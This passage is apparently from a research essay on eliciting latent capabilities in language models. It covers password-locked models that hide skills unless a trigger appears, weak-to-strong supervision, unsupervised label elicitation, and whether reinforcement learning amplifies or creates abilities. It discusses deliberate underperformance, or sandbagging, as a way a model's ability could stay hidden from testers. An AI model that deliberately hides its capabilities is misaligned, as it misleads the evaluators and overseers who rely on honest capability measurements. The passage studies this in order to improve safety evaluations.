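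The researchers also tried RL, which can be used when nobody can demonstrate a task well but somebody can recognise a good answer. They scored each answer 1 if correct and 0 otherwise. In expert iteration, they sampled 640 answers from the locked model, trained it on the best 64, and repeated this 50 times. In a second method, the model wrote two answers to each of 1,100 problems, and the researchers trained it to raise the probability of the better answer relative to the worse. They ran 12 rounds of this.

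Both methods recovered most of the hidden ability at coding and explaining faults, but did worse at mathematics. Pythia 1B is so bad at mathematics that a model imitating it almost never writes a correct solution, which left RL with little to reinforce. When the locked model imitated random tokens instead, RL could not get started.

The number of attempts explains why this happens. If 1% of answers are correct, a round of 640 yields about six to learn from. If one in 100,000 is correct, all 50 rounds together will probably yield none, however good the model would be with the password. Fine-tuning briefly on a few mediocre answers from Pythia 7B before switching to RL often reached a high score in fewer steps than RL alone. Demonstrations may therefore help RL get started even when they are too poor to be worth copying.

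### How far the password results carry over

A password-locked model has been trained to use the hidden skill, since half of its locking examples had good answers. A naturally latent ability may never have appeared in the model's output, so it may be harder to elicit with a few demonstrations. The lock may also be easy to undo if it is just a simple rule for checking the prompt. The weak models were also trained on the strong models' answers, which probably gave RL more partial successes to build on than it would have in other settings.

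Greenblatt and colleagues tested one of these worries on small models trained from scratch. Each model had to apply a sequence of simple functions to four digits. Without the password, half of the 32 functions did nothing. Models trained with the lock from the start needed two to four times as many demonstrations to unlock as models that acquired it in later fine-tuning. They still needed only a small number, so the main result doesn't seem to depend on the lock being added late, at least in a toy task.

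*The Elicitation Game* (2025) made password-locked models harder to unlock by training them to disrupt their own internal representations when the password was missing. Careful prompting still recovered the hidden ability on multiple-choice questions, but only fine-tuning recovered it on a coding task. A developer who tests a model with prompts alone may therefore miss ability that a short fine-tuning run would reveal.

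The main limit of these experiments for predicting when dangerous capabilities will appear is that the demonstrators were more capable than the models trained on their demonstrations. The coding test included only problems that GPT-4 could solve, and the locked models were far weaker than GPT-4. The results show that good demonstrations can recover an ability that the demonstrators also have, but they provide little evidence about abilities that no demonstrator has. Redwood Research points out that such stress tests can't easily go further, because they can check recovery only up to a level that someone has already seen the model reach.

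### When the model is better than its teachers

In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI (2023) wanted to study students that exceed their teachers. Humans could still supervise most of what models did at the time, so the researchers used a small model as the teacher instead of a human.

They fine-tuned a small model on correct answers and had it label new examples, with errors. They fine-tuned a larger pretrained model on those labels. They also fine-tuned a copy of the larger model on correct labels, to estimate the best it could do. If W is the teacher's accuracy, S the student's and C the accuracy of the copy that had correct labels, then

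performance gap recovered = (S − W) / (C − W).

For example, if the teacher scores 60%, the student 75% and the copy 90%, the student has recovered half of the gap between the teacher and the copy. A student that exactly imitated its teacher would also score 60% and recover none of the gap.

The students nearly always beat their teachers, but by very different amounts. On 22 language tasks, GPT-4 typically recovered about half of the gap when taught by a GPT-2-level model. On chess puzzles, students recovered almost nothing from the weakest teachers and over 40% from teachers close to their own strength. Students did worst at predicting which of two chatbot answers people would prefer, usually recovering about 10% and almost never more than 20%.

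Burns and colleagues suggest that a student can be more accurate than the labels it trains on because pretraining has already given it a good grasp of the task, and the labels mainly indicate which task to do. The teacher's mistakes follow no pattern that is easy for the student to learn. Larger students copied fewer of these mistakes than smaller ones did.

But the students began to copy their teachers' errors if training continued. When the teacher was much weaker than the student, the student's accuracy often rose at first and then fell, even before the student had seen every label once. The SFT formula predicts this fall, since a perfect copy of the teacher recovers none of the gap. On the language tasks, stopping at the best moment would have recovered about 15 percentage points more of the gap than training to the end, but finding that moment requires the correct answers, which people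 supervising a superhuman model would not have.

The researchers also added a term to the training penalty that strengthens the student's confident predictions, even when they contradict the teacher. For the largest student and the weakest teacher, this raised the median recovery on language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80%. The added term helped less, or did harm, when teacher and student were close in ability. Using a chain of models, each teaching a slightly larger one, helped on chess, but no method worked well in every setting.

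These experiments probably make recovery look easier than it would be with a superhuman model. The students' pretraining text contained plenty of human-level work on similar tasks, but superhuman work would mostly be missing from such text. A future model will also have learned a great deal about how people make mistakes, so it may copy a human teacher's errors more easily than those of a small model.

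The preference results come closest to what the worrying argument describes. If a teacher scores 60% and the student could score 90%, recovering a tenth of the gap puts the student at 63%, so it looks only slightly better than its teacher despite being capable of much more. The results show that such a gap can exist when weak teachers supervise a task of judgement. However, the hidden ability was not superhuman, and fine-tuning on correct labels brought it out.

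### What a human-level score shows

Demonstrations are good evidence about a model's ability up to roughly the demonstrators' level, and weak evidence about anything above it.

Suppose a model trained with SFT on 100 repairs by expert programmers still fails at repairs the experts find easy. It probably lacks the ability, because far fewer demonstrations restored most of the hidden coding ability in the password experiments. If the model instead matches the experts, its limit may be at their level or far beyond it, and SFT could produce much the same score in either case.

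If a model is more capable than its demonstrators, some of that extra ability would usually be visible, as it was in the weak-to-strong experiments. But those researchers had an answer key. Experts who grade a repair that is better than their own may not recognise that it is better, and may even mark it wrong. Developers can raise the demonstrators' level by giving them more time or having them work in teams, but the evidence still becomes weak once the model exceeds that higher level.

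So a human-level score after SFT is compatible with the premise that latent capability is by then far above human level, but it isn't evidence for that premise. Such evidence would have to come from a way of eliciting ability that doesn't depend on human teachers.

### Training a model on its own labels

*Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* presents one such method, Internal Coherence Maximization (ICM). A pretrained model labels a set of examples itself, and the developer then fine-tunes the model on those labels. The method looks for the labels with the highest score on

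U = α · Σ log p(yᵢ | xᵢ, all the other labels) − number of contradictions.

The sum is high when the model could predict each label from the others, which happens when the labels follow a single idea the model already has, such as mathematical correctness. On its own, the sum would also favour labelling every answer "true". The second term prevents that by counting contradictions, such as two different answers to one problem both labelled "true". The number α sets the balance between the two terms.

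Trying every possible set of labels would take far too long, so the search starts with about eight random labels. It then picks an example, gives it the label the model rates most probable given the others, and fixes any contradictions. It keeps the change if the score rises, and occasionally if the score falls, to avoid getting stuck. The search can return to an example and relabel it, so early mistakes do little lasting damage.

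The researchers compared this with fine-tuning on correct labels or on labels from people. They used Llama 3.1 8B for checking mathematics and Llama 3.1 70B for the other tasks.

| Task | Correct labels | ICM labels | Human labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checking solutions to school mathematics | 78.1% | 77.0% | – |
| Telling true claims from common misconceptions | 92.0% | 90.9% | – |
| Choosing the more helpful and harmless answer | – | 68.0% | 65.5% |
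| Telling which of two blog posts a man wrote | 80.5% | 79.7% | – |

Without any examples, the same pretrained models scored close to chance on the first three tasks, at about 48% on mathematics, 60% on misconceptions and 50% on choosing between answers. Nearly all of their measured ability was therefore latent, and they could show it without a teacher.

The blog task is the most relevant to abilities above the human level. The five recruited annotators were right 60% of the time, and prompting the model with their labels did not bring out all of its ability. ICM came within a point of what correct labels achieved. This is a narrow case of a pretrained model having an ability that its human teachers lacked and could not fully draw out.

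The researchers also used a version of ICM to help train an assistant from the pretrained Claude 4 Sonnet. The pretrained model labelled 5,000 pairs of answers, and a second model learned from those labels to score the assistant during RL. On average, the assistant did as well as one trained with Anthropic's production-quality human labels. It scored higher on chat and safety but lower on mathematics and code, so good human labels evidently still help on tasks where people can tell most clearly what is right.

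ICM can only bring out ideas that are already prominent in the model. The researchers made up a task in which the better poem was always the one that mentioned the sun, without telling the model about this preference. ICM did no better than chance.

More troubling, a method of this kind can find the wrong idea. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) tested several ways to elicit correct answers without human labels on the task itself. It did not test ICM, but it included a procedure that needs less compute and produces labels of similar accuracy. It also tested whether training on easy questions, which people can label, carried over to hard ones.

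When the researchers added to each mathematics prompt a character who agreed with one of two solutions at random, most methods lost more than ten percentage points of accuracy. Adding extra punctuation lowered accuracy by less than five points for most methods. The researchers also used a prompt to ask which statements by politicians and others were factually correct, but nearly all the methods produced labels that matched political leaning better than truth. Many methods also produced labels with about as much confidence for political opinions, which have no correct answer, as for mathematics.

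Canavan and colleagues warn that such failures may go unnoticed. They could measure the errors because they had the correct answers. No one would have those answers for a task beyond human ability, and a set of coherent but wrong labels would look much like a discovery. A low score from one of these methods is also poor evidence that a model has no superhuman ability.

### When demonstrations are enough

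SFT on demonstrations should reveal roughly what a model can do if all of these conditions hold:

- The demonstrators do the task at least as well as the model could.
- The model can do its best work by the demonstrators' methods.
- The ability is prominent enough in the model for examples to pick it out.
- There are enough demonstrations, and they resemble the work that matters.
- Training on examples is able to bring out the ability at all.

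Even then, a low score could be misleading if the model deliberately underperforms. But Redwood Research is also concerned about more ordinary failures, which can occur when a model isn't doing this.

One limit of human demonstrations is that the best strategy for a model may not be a human one. On RE-Bench, agents checked their scores far more often than people did and generated large trees of written reasoning. An agent that learned to imitate a careful human researcher would give up both habits and might do worse. Models also know things that demonstrators don't. For example, a model might recognise the owner of an anonymous account from the writing style, which a tester in a hurry would never think to demonstrate. RL can search for better strategies, but some tasks allow so many strategies that the search may miss the best one.

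This failure can occur even in a model that is worse than people at most tasks. Such a model can still be better than its demonstrators at parts of a task, and SFT will tend to remove that advantage.

A simpler problem is having too few demonstrations. If one example of a long research project takes an expert a week, 100 examples take about two years of work. The password experiments suggest that a handful may be enough, but their tasks were short and the hidden abilities were unusually easy to pick out. Training on a large set can also leave gaps. If a model falls short on only one kind of task in 100, fixing the shortfall barely changes the average penalty, so training may leave it in place, which would matter a great deal if that task were the dangerous one.

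The hardest failure to test for involves abilities that a model acquires while it works. Suppose a future model keeps updating an internal memory, and training teaches it to learn from a few days of experience. It might then also learn well from a month of experience, though no one trained it to. To bring this out with SFT, a developer would need month-long demonstrations, and training on such long sequences often fails to converge. The ability could therefore appear in use although no fine-tuning run had ever produced it. Redwood Research raises this possibility for models with a different design from today's usual one. A password experiment could not settle the question, because researchers cannot lock away an ability they have no way to measure.

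## What reinforcement learning adds: old abilities made reliable, or new ones

Reinforcement learning (RL) can make a model better than the people whose demonstrations it learned from, because it needs only a way to score the model's own attempts. The second premise of the worrying argument is that RL, too, only brings out abilities the model gained in pretraining. If so, a model that reaches human level through RL already had that ability and may have much more that training hasn't yet brought out. But if RL builds new abilities, a model can reach human level without having any further ability to bring out.

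### How RL changes the odds of an answer

For a single prompt, the RL objective given earlier is

maximise E[R(y)] − β · KL(q ‖ p₀).

The starting model gives a possible answer y with probability p₀(y), and the trained model gives it with probability q(y). E is an average over the trained model's answers. As before, R is the score and β is the weight of the KL penalty. Li and Liu derive the best possible q:

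q(y) = p₀(y) · exp(R(y)/β) / Z.

The exponential, exp, turns each score into a multiplier, so an answer with a higher score gains probability. Z is the sum of p₀(y) · exp(R(y)/β) over all answers, and dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to one.

To check the solution, call it q\* and rearrange it to give R(y) = β log(q\*(y)/p₀(y)) + β log Z. Substituting this into the objective gives β log Z − β · KL(q ‖ q\*). Training can't change the first term, and the KL divergence is zero when q equals q\* and positive otherwise, so q\* maximizes the objective.

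Suppose a model repairs the shop's checkout program correctly in 1% of attempts. A correct repair scores 1, anything else scores 0, and β is 0.2. The multiplier is exp(1/0.2) = exp(5), or about 148, for a correct repair and exp(0) = 1 for a wrong one. Correct repairs then have a total weight of 0.01 × 148 = 1.48, and wrong ones have 0.99 × 1 = 0.99. The new success rate is 1.48 / (1.48 + 0.99), or about 60%.

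As with the stacking robot, the result depends heavily on β. With β = 0.5 the success rate would rise only to 7%, but with β = 0.1 it would exceed 99%. Li and Liu point out that a rare behaviour can therefore seem to appear suddenly, once its score advantage outweighs its low starting probability.

The formula also implies that training doesn't change the relative frequency of two answers with the same score. Scoring answers as right or wrong therefore doesn't favour superhuman solutions over adequate ones. If the base model writes an ordinary correct repair 100 times as often as a brilliant one, and both pass the tests, the ratio after training is still 100 to 1.

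Real training falls short of this ideal because, as in the password experiments, RL has nothing to reinforce when the model never produces a correct answer. In GRPO, a widely used RL method, the model writes a group of answers to each problem, and training makes an answer more likely if it scores above the group's average. With eight answers per group and a 1% success rate, about 92% of groups contain no correct answer, so the model learns nothing from them. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) points out that the problems that most require new reasoning therefore provide no training signal.

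### One success in 100 attempts

A model with a 1% success rate looks incompetent when it has one attempt, but over 100 attempts its chance of at least one success is

pass@100 = 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63%.

The trained model in the example succeeds 60% of the time on its first attempt, which is about the base model's chance of succeeding at least once in 100 attempts. On a benchmark made up of such problems, the score would rise from 1% to 60%, even though the base model could already solve most of them given enough attempts. The gain is very useful to a shop that wants its checkout fixed, but it isn't evidence of a new ability.

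To separate the two kinds of gain, researchers therefore compare the base and trained models over many attempts. If the trained model's lead disappears as the number of attempts, k, grows, training mainly made the model succeed more often at problems the base model could already solve. A lead that lasts is harder to interpret, because the base model might still catch up at a larger k.

### Base models that catch up

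The best-known evidence for amplification comes from *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025). They compared models trained with RL to the same models before that training, on mathematics, programming and questions about images. The main mathematics models had 7 to 32 billion parameters. The training checked each answer automatically, for example by comparing it with a known solution or running a set of program tests.

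The RL-trained models did better on the first attempt, but with tens or hundreds of attempts, the base models caught up and then overtook them. On the mathematics benchmark Minerva, the largest base model solved about 9% more problems than its RL-trained version when each had 128 attempts. Two other RL-trained models known for strong results on a hard competition also lost their early lead.

Some of the base models' successes could have been lucky guesses, so the researchers read the reasoning behind correct answers to problems that a model rarely solved. For 24 of 25 such school mathematics problems, the base model had produced at least one sound line of reasoning. The RL-trained model had done so for 23 of its 25. The programming results showed the same pattern, and guessing is unlikely to explain them because a program has to pass every test.

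In one training run, first-attempt success on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, but the share of those problems the model could solve within 256 attempts fell. The reweighting formula, which raises the probability of a correct answer on every problem, can't explain the fall. It probably happened because a network uses the same parameters for all problems, so strengthening a method that works on many of them can make the model less likely to use a rarer method that a few of them need.

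Yue and colleagues tried using 32 answers per problem in training instead of eight, and making the trained model's output more random. Both changes helped slightly, but the base model still scored higher. They also compared six RL algorithms. With all six, the trained model's first-attempt score was more than 40 percentage points below the base model's score with 256 attempts.

That last figure gives the worrying argument some support, because it shows that a large elicitation gap remains after RL. But the gap consists of mathematics problems with known answers, some of which the model solves only occasionally. The figure doesn't show that the model could do mathematics no person can.

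By contrast, a small model trained on the written reasoning of DeepSeek-R1, a much more capable model, clearly beat its base model however many attempts the two were given. Ma, Liang and colleagues found a similar contrast in *Learning What Reinforcement Learning Can't* (2026). They had a model try each of 1,000 mathematics questions eight times, then trained one copy with RL and another with supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on solutions from DeepSeek-R1. RL did better on questions the model had usually answered correctly, and SFT did better on questions the model had missed all eight times.

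So training after pretraining can add abilities, at least when a better teacher supplies the solutions. But the developer of the most capable model has no better model to copy and would have to get such solutions from people or from RL itself.

These results establish amplification for fairly small models trained on problems that need a single answer and no tools. Yue and colleagues leave open whether larger-scale RL would eventually overtake the base model. They also suggest that agents could gain new abilities, because agents act over many steps and learn from what happens.

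### Learning to combine skills

A model might know every step of a solution but never combine the steps. If RL teaches it to combine them, RL has built an ability from parts that pretraining supplied. Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested this in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))* with made-up functions that transform strings. Suppose f reverses a string and g repeats its last letter. A model could learn both functions and still fail at f(g(x)), which requires applying f to the result of g.

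Yuan and colleagues first taught their models the separate functions and held back the combinations. They report that RL then taught the models to combine functions, and that this skill carried over to new settings. Because the functions were artificial and the researchers controlled which ones the models saw, it is hard to attribute the result to pretraining data. They compare this learning to how people build new mental skills from old ones.

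Other experiments have had less success. *Select and Improve* (2026) tested RL on chains of problems in which each answer feeds into the next. When the SFT examples included two-part chains, RL extended the skill to chains of three to five parts. Without those examples, RL did not improve performance, even though the model could do each part. The paper acknowledges a tension with Yuan and colleagues' result.

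*OMEGA* (2025) tested whether models could combine mathematical skills. After RL on two separate skills, models often scored above 69% on each, but they almost always failed to generalise to problems that needed both. The exceptions involved conceptually close skills. Accuracy mostly stayed near zero on problems that needed a different strategy from the one in training. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) found that training on combined tasks also improves the separate skills, but that training on those skills separately may not be enough for the combined task.

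*How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (Park, Kaur and Arora, 2025) examines what models learn during RL training on Countdown, a task in which a player combines given numbers to reach a target, such as making 24 from 2, 5 and 7 with (5 + 7) × 2. The trained models solved puzzles with more numbers than those in training, including some that needed forms of expression absent from training. They learned balanced forms, such as (a + b) × (c − d), before deeply nested ones, and still had trouble with expressions nested on the right, such as a − (b × (c + d)).

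These studies are strong evidence that RL can create new abilities. They also show that a model can have the skills a task requires without being able to combine them, which makes a large reserve of hidden abilities less likely. For example, a model that knows a lot about chemistry, programming and project planning may be unable to combine them until it has practised doing so.

### Agents that search for information

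Combining steps is especially important for agents, because what an agent finds at one step often determines what it should do next. For example, to name the nationality of a film's director, an agent must first find out who the director is. An agent allowed only one search per attempt can't reliably answer, however many attempts it has.

In *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026) measured performance with PASS@(k,T), the chance of at least one success in k attempts when each attempt allows T rounds of interaction. They trained two versions of a 7-billion-parameter model on the same 200 questions, one through supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on expert demonstrations and the other through RL with a reward for each correct answer.

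They then tested all three versions on three kinds of problems, with 100 of each kind. The table shows how many each version solved at least once in 64 attempts. The question-answering tasks allowed up to five rounds of searching.

| Problems | Base | SFT | RL | Gained by RL over base | Lost by RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, without search | 84 | 89 | 84 | 3 | 3 |
| Questions needing two independent searches | 82 | 85 | 86 | 5 | 1 |
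| Questions where the second search depends on the first | 77 | 73 | 81 | 5 | 1 |

On the dependent searches, the RL version did slightly worse than the base model on the first attempt (33.5% against 36.3%). It moved ahead at about four attempts, and its lead was largest at 64. This is the opposite of what Yue and colleagues found, and Zhai and colleagues conclude that RL expanded what the agent could do.

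The evidence for that conclusion is weak. If six problems were equally likely to change in either direction, a split at least as uneven as five to one would occur about 22% of the time. Three mathematics problems changed in each direction even though the training contained no mathematics, so some of the changes are clearly noise. A base model that answers a question correctly 2% of the time also has a 27% chance of failing it on all 64 attempts.

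Zhai and colleagues themselves describe the mechanism as reweighting. The base model assigned fairly high probability to the searches in the RL version's successful attempts, and somewhat lower probability to the reasoning. Neither version gained much from extra rounds after the second. RL seems mainly to have improved how the agent used what it found. It is reasonable to call this an expansion of ability if ability means success within 64 attempts, but these results give little reason to think the agent acquired an entirely new method.

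The comparison with SFT is clearer. On dependent searches, the SFT version solved three problems that the base model didn't, but failed seven that the base model solved. Over 64 attempts per question, the base model used about 40 different sequences of searches, the RL version about 46, and the SFT version only about 15. Training on demonstrations had apparently replaced many of the model's own approaches, including some that worked.

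*KARL* (2026), a report by the software company Databricks on its own search agents, describes larger gains. Three rounds of RL on writing reports from biomedical papers raised one agent's average score from 66 to 85. The better of two attempts by the trained agent scored higher than the best of 16 attempts by GLM 4.5 Air, the model it started from.

Amplifying existing abilities could produce this pattern on its own, although Databricks takes it as evidence that RL did more. In the checkout example, reweighting raised the model's success rate from 1% to 60%. The trained model would have an 84% chance of succeeding at least once in two attempts, while the starting model would have only a 15% chance in 16 attempts. Sixteen attempts are too few to show what the starting model can do only rarely.

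The same problem affects a second result in the report. Databricks sorted training questions by how a model did in 16 attempts, before and after RL on a different search task. Of the questions the starting model never answered correctly, the trained model answered 37.2% correctly at least once. The company had left these questions out of the RL training, so the trained model must have used something it learned elsewhere.

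That is good evidence of general improvement, but failing 16 times doesn't show that a model lacks an ability. A model that succeeds on one attempt in 20 has a 44% chance of failing all 16, and one that succeeds on one attempt in 100 has an 85% chance. The starting model would have solved some of the unsolved questions if it had tried them another 16 times.

*KARL* also reports that RL improved the model's ability to summarise its notes, which a search agent has to do when they grow too long. Training rewarded the summaries only through the final answer. When the trained model wrote summaries for an untrained searcher, the searcher's score rose from 0.44 to 0.54. RL had evidently taught the model more than how to pick its final answers, although this comparison doesn't show how well the starting model could have summarised with better instructions.

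### RL begun early in pretraining

Most experiments apply RL to a finished base model, whose training data researchers often can't inspect. In *RL Excursions during Pre-Training*, Bansal, Mohri and colleagues (2026) instead trained a 1-billion-parameter model from scratch on 50 billion tokens and saved copies along the way. They then applied RL directly to some copies, and SFT followed by RL to others.

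After only 4 billion tokens, direct RL raised first-attempt accuracy on school mathematics from about 2% to about 18%. It also raised the share of problems the model solved within 32 attempts. When SFT came first, RL still raised first-attempt accuracy but lowered the share solved within 32 attempts. Bansal and colleagues conclude that the narrowing found in other studies comes from applying RL after SFT.

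This explanation doesn't fit all the evidence. The mathematics models that Yue and colleagues studied went straight from pretraining to RL, and they narrowed too. The number of attempts may account for part of the difference. Some of Yue's base models needed hundreds of attempts to catch up with the RL-trained ones, whereas Bansal and colleagues stopped at 32. RL also failed on some runs with the earliest copies, and the 18% figure comes from runs that worked.

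Although RL could start surprisingly early, other results from the same experiments show how much it depends on pretraining. The more problems a copy solved in repeated attempts before RL, the better it generally did afterward. Direct RL was less effective on harder competition problems. Adding 10 billion math-rich tokens to pretraining increased the gain from RL far more than quadrupling the model's size did.

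### Asking what the model could reach beforehand

Part of the dispute comes from treating all uses of RL as the same. Li and Liu propose asking whether training changed a model's accessible support, meaning what it can produce within a realistic number of attempts. They describe four regimes, which the table illustrates with invented examples.

| Regime | Before training | What training has to do | Example |
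|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstration-covered elicitation | The model often produces the behaviour | Make it consistent | Giving a patch in the requested format |
| Tail reweighting | The behaviour is rare but turns up in repeated attempts | Make the rare success common | A repair that works once in 100 attempts |
| Barrier-crossing discovery | Success needs a long run of unlikely steps | Change how the model searches or reward useful steps | Rebuilding the whole payment system |
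| Unsupported | No attempt ever reaches the behaviour | Supply new information, tools or skills | Using a programming language the model has never seen |

The first two regimes are elicitation, and crossing a barrier counts as creation. The boundary matters because a model can go from almost never finishing a task to finishing it often without learning a new skill for any step. If a task has 20 steps and the model gets each one right half the time, it completes the task about once in a million attempts. If practice on shorter tasks raises its success at each step to 95%, it will complete the whole task 36% of the time.

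Li and Liu propose a way of classifying results and report no experiments. Their classification also depends on how many attempts a laboratory can make. A laboratory that can make a million attempts would call the 20-step task a rare success, while one limited to 100 would call it unsupported or behind a barrier.

*Primitives and Paths* (Qu, 2026) offers something closer to a test, based on two measurements taken before RL. Full-solution support is how often the model produces a complete correct solution. Primitive coverage is how well it performs each necessary step when given the right starting point and told which step to do. If both are high, RL should amplify what the model can already do. If the model can do the steps but rarely completes the task, its difficulty is combining them. If it lacks some of the steps, it needs to learn them first.

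To test composition, Qu also suggests giving the model the first few steps of a known solution and measuring how often it finishes. A large improvement shows that the model can do the later steps but has trouble reaching them.

Qu's experiments used two operations on strings of five digits. F moves the first digit to the end, and G adds 3 to the first digit, with 9 wrapping round to 0. Applying F and then G to 52741 gives 27415 and then 57415. Each test problem combined two to four operations and used both F and G. Qu trained three small models, each on different examples, tested them on 150 new problems with 64 attempts at each, and then gave all three the same RL training.

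The table shows average first-attempt success before and after RL.

| Training before RL | Qwen3-1.7B | Gemma-3-1B | Qwen2.5-1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| F only | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% |
| F and G separately | 0% → 0% | 0% → 48% | 0% → 0% |
| F and G, plus 100 combined examples | 6% → 45% | 55% → 98% | 5% → 31% |
| F and G, plus 300 combined examples | 75% → 99% | 96% → 99% | 19% → 87% |

After separate training on each operation, all three models performed both almost perfectly, but none solved any of the test problems that combined them. RL then failed to improve two of the models. Training on a hundred combined examples was enough to produce occasional successes, and RL then improved performance much further. This helps reconcile the earlier findings on composition. RL can teach a model to combine skills it has, provided that the model sometimes produces a combination that works.

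Gemma is the exception. It failed all 9,600 attempts on the test problems before RL but reached 48% afterward. Qu found that before RL it had solved six of the 2,000 training problems at least once in 64 attempts. Those few successes were enough to start learning, and what it learned carried over to problems it had never solved.

A safety test that found no success in 9,600 attempts would have badly understated what this model could do after a little more training. It is also hard to say whether RL amplified an ability or created one, because training made a few rare successes more frequent, and in the process the model acquired a general method it had almost never shown.

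The experiments do not yet show that measuring primitive skills improves predictions beyond counting complete solutions. Some models trained on F and then on 300 combined examples could use G within a chain, although they almost always failed when asked for G alone. The models and tasks were also tiny. The same measurements would be much harder to make on a real software project, which has many solutions and no agreed list of steps.

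### What a reserve of rare successes would be worth

If RL builds an ability, a model can reach human level without having been superhuman beforehand. Further training might take it well past human level, but it would not already have had that greater ability when it first matched a professional.

If RL only amplifies abilities the base model already has, there is a reserve of untapped ability, but the experiments suggest that it consists largely of rare successes. Suppose a base model solves a human-level problem once in 1,000 attempts on average. It has about a 63% chance of solving it at least once in 1,000 tries, and RL might eventually make it succeed nearly every time. The solutions would be no better than before, and a competent professional could still have written them.

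Far superhuman ability would require the model to find solutions that the best experts can't. Success on an easier problem is weak evidence of how often it could do that. Rare success may not even extend to a larger job at human level. If a project has ten stages, each as hard as the first problem, a model that succeeds at each stage once in 1,000 attempts has one chance in 10³⁰ of completing them all in a single run. If it succeeded at each stage 90% of the time, it would complete the project about a third of the time, but by then its ability on the separate stages would be easy to see.

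These findings don't rule out hidden superhuman abilities. The main benchmarks in these studies have answers that people already know, so they can't measure how often a base model produces something that exceeds what the best experts can do. A particular model could also have abilities that its training missed, even if the second premise isn't true of RL in general. But the usual evidence for amplification is that a base model eventually solves the same problems as its RL-trained version, which shows hidden competence only at roughly the level of those problems.

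How developers score answers affects which abilities could stay hidden. A program that verifies solutions automatically can reward one that no expert would have thought of, and RL can make that solution common if the model ever produces it. Performance on such tasks can therefore visibly rise past human level. If people grade the answers, training may stop favouring improvements that they can't recognise, and a larger gap could persist between what the model can do and what it shows.

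A model can be dangerous even if it rarely performs at human level. An attacker trying to break into a computer system may be able to test thousands of attempts automatically and needs only one to work. A model that succeeds once in 1,000 attempts may already be useful to that attacker, even though it would be far too unreliable for ordinary work.

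## How far above their displayed performance systems have turned out to be

The third premise of the worrying argument is that by the time a model's displayed performance reaches human level, its latent capability is already far above it. Enough systems have learned from people that we can check this premise against their results. Some reached human level only after long further training and showed no sign of greater latent capability. In others, using the same trained network differently raised its performance enormously.

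The clearest cases come from games, because a score or rating shows how a system compares with people. Most of these cases are several years old and involve much narrower systems than today's language models.

### Human level with little in reserve

In *Combining imitation and deep reinforcement learning to human-level performance*, Giammarino, Dunne and colleagues (2022) studied people looking for coins in a virtual field 160 metres square. The field held 325 coins, most of them in four clusters, and nobody told the players where the clusters were. After a day of practice, five players made ten eight-minute runs each and collected about 244 coins per run.

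The researchers trained a separate neural network to imitate each of the 50 human runs. At every step the network received its position, whether there was a coin within eight metres, and the direction of the nearest one, and chose one of eight directions to move in. None of the 50 networks did as well as the people. The researchers then trained each network further with RL, giving it one point per coin. After ten million steps, 39 of the 50 beat the average human run, and 31 beat the run they had imitated. RL from scratch did far worse in the same number of steps.

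Five of the 50 human runs collected more than 85% of the coins, and none of the trained networks did. Reinforcement learning (RL), which rewarded coins directly, improved the networks but left them within the human range. It should have taken at least some of them past the best players if they had a superhuman ability that didn't show under imitation. Their design may have held them back, since they had no memory and could not keep track of which clusters they had emptied. When the researchers also withheld the information about nearby coins, RL no longer improved on imitation.

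The networks learned something fairly general from RL. The researchers moved the clusters and gave the networks two million more steps of practice. Of the 50 networks that had already trained with RL, 46 then collected more than 80% of the coins, compared with nine of the 50 that had trained only by imitation.

A human demonstration can also help RL even if the system doesn't imitate it. In the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, the player has to climb ladders, swing from a rope and jump over a skull before earning any points. If each of five such manoeuvres succeeded by chance one time in ten, random play would complete all five once in 100,000 tries. OpenAI's *Learning Montezuma's Revenge from a single demonstration* (2018) avoided this problem by starting the agent near the end of one recorded human game. Once the agent matched or beat the demonstrator's score from there in at least 20% of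 its tries, training moved the starting point a little earlier, so the agent had only a little more to discover at each stage. This continued until it was playing the whole game.

The agent scored 74,500, higher than any previously published result, but this score made it look more capable than it was. This is the opposite of an elicitation gap, in which a system can do more than its score suggests. When OpenAI changed the game slightly, so that it repeated the agent's previous action a quarter of the time, the average score fell to 10,000. OpenAI had the impression that such disturbances hurt human players less. Some training runs also failed, and the method worked much less well on two other Atari games, Gravitar and Pitfall.

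*Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Vinyals, Babuschkin et al.) describes how AlphaStar, an agent for the strategy game StarCraft II, first learned to predict human players' actions from recorded games. This alone put it above 84% of ranked players. After 44 days of RL against a league that grew to almost 900 versions of itself, it was above 99.8% of them. An earlier agent that had only imitated people could already beat the game's built-in "Elite" opponent, roughly as good as a gold-level human player, in 95% of games (DeepMind, 2019).

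The length of the training counts against the view that the imitator had this ability all along and RL brought it out. Human data clearly helped a lot, though. In a simplified version of the experiment, the agent's rating was 1,540 with full use of human data and only 149 without any. Vinyals and colleagues explain that an agent that has learned to fight with ground units will do worse at first if it builds aircraft and uses them clumsily, so RL discourages it from trying. The agent can learn from human games that aircraft are worth building, and RL can then teach it to use them well. On this account, the agent got its range of strategies from imitation and most of its skill from practice.

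Imitation can even leave a system without some of its demonstrators' abilities. *Posterior Behavioral Cloning* (Wagenmaker, Dong and colleagues, 2025) analyses this problem in robots. Suppose a person uses an unusual grip once in 100 attempts and a robot learns from 20 demonstrations. There is an 82% chance (0.99²⁰) that the grip never appears in them. If it doesn't, a robot that copies the demonstrations exactly will never try the grip, so RL can't reinforce it.

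Wagenmaker and colleagues use a number γ to measure how well a robot covers its demonstrator's behaviour. The robot must give every action at least γ times the probability that the demonstrator does. When γ is small, the robot may need about 1/γ times as many attempts as the person to produce some useful action. To fix this, they train the robot to spread probability over a wider range of actions in situations where it has seen few demonstrations. In their experiments, this made later RL more effective without reducing the robot's performance before RL.

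### Chess models that imitate people

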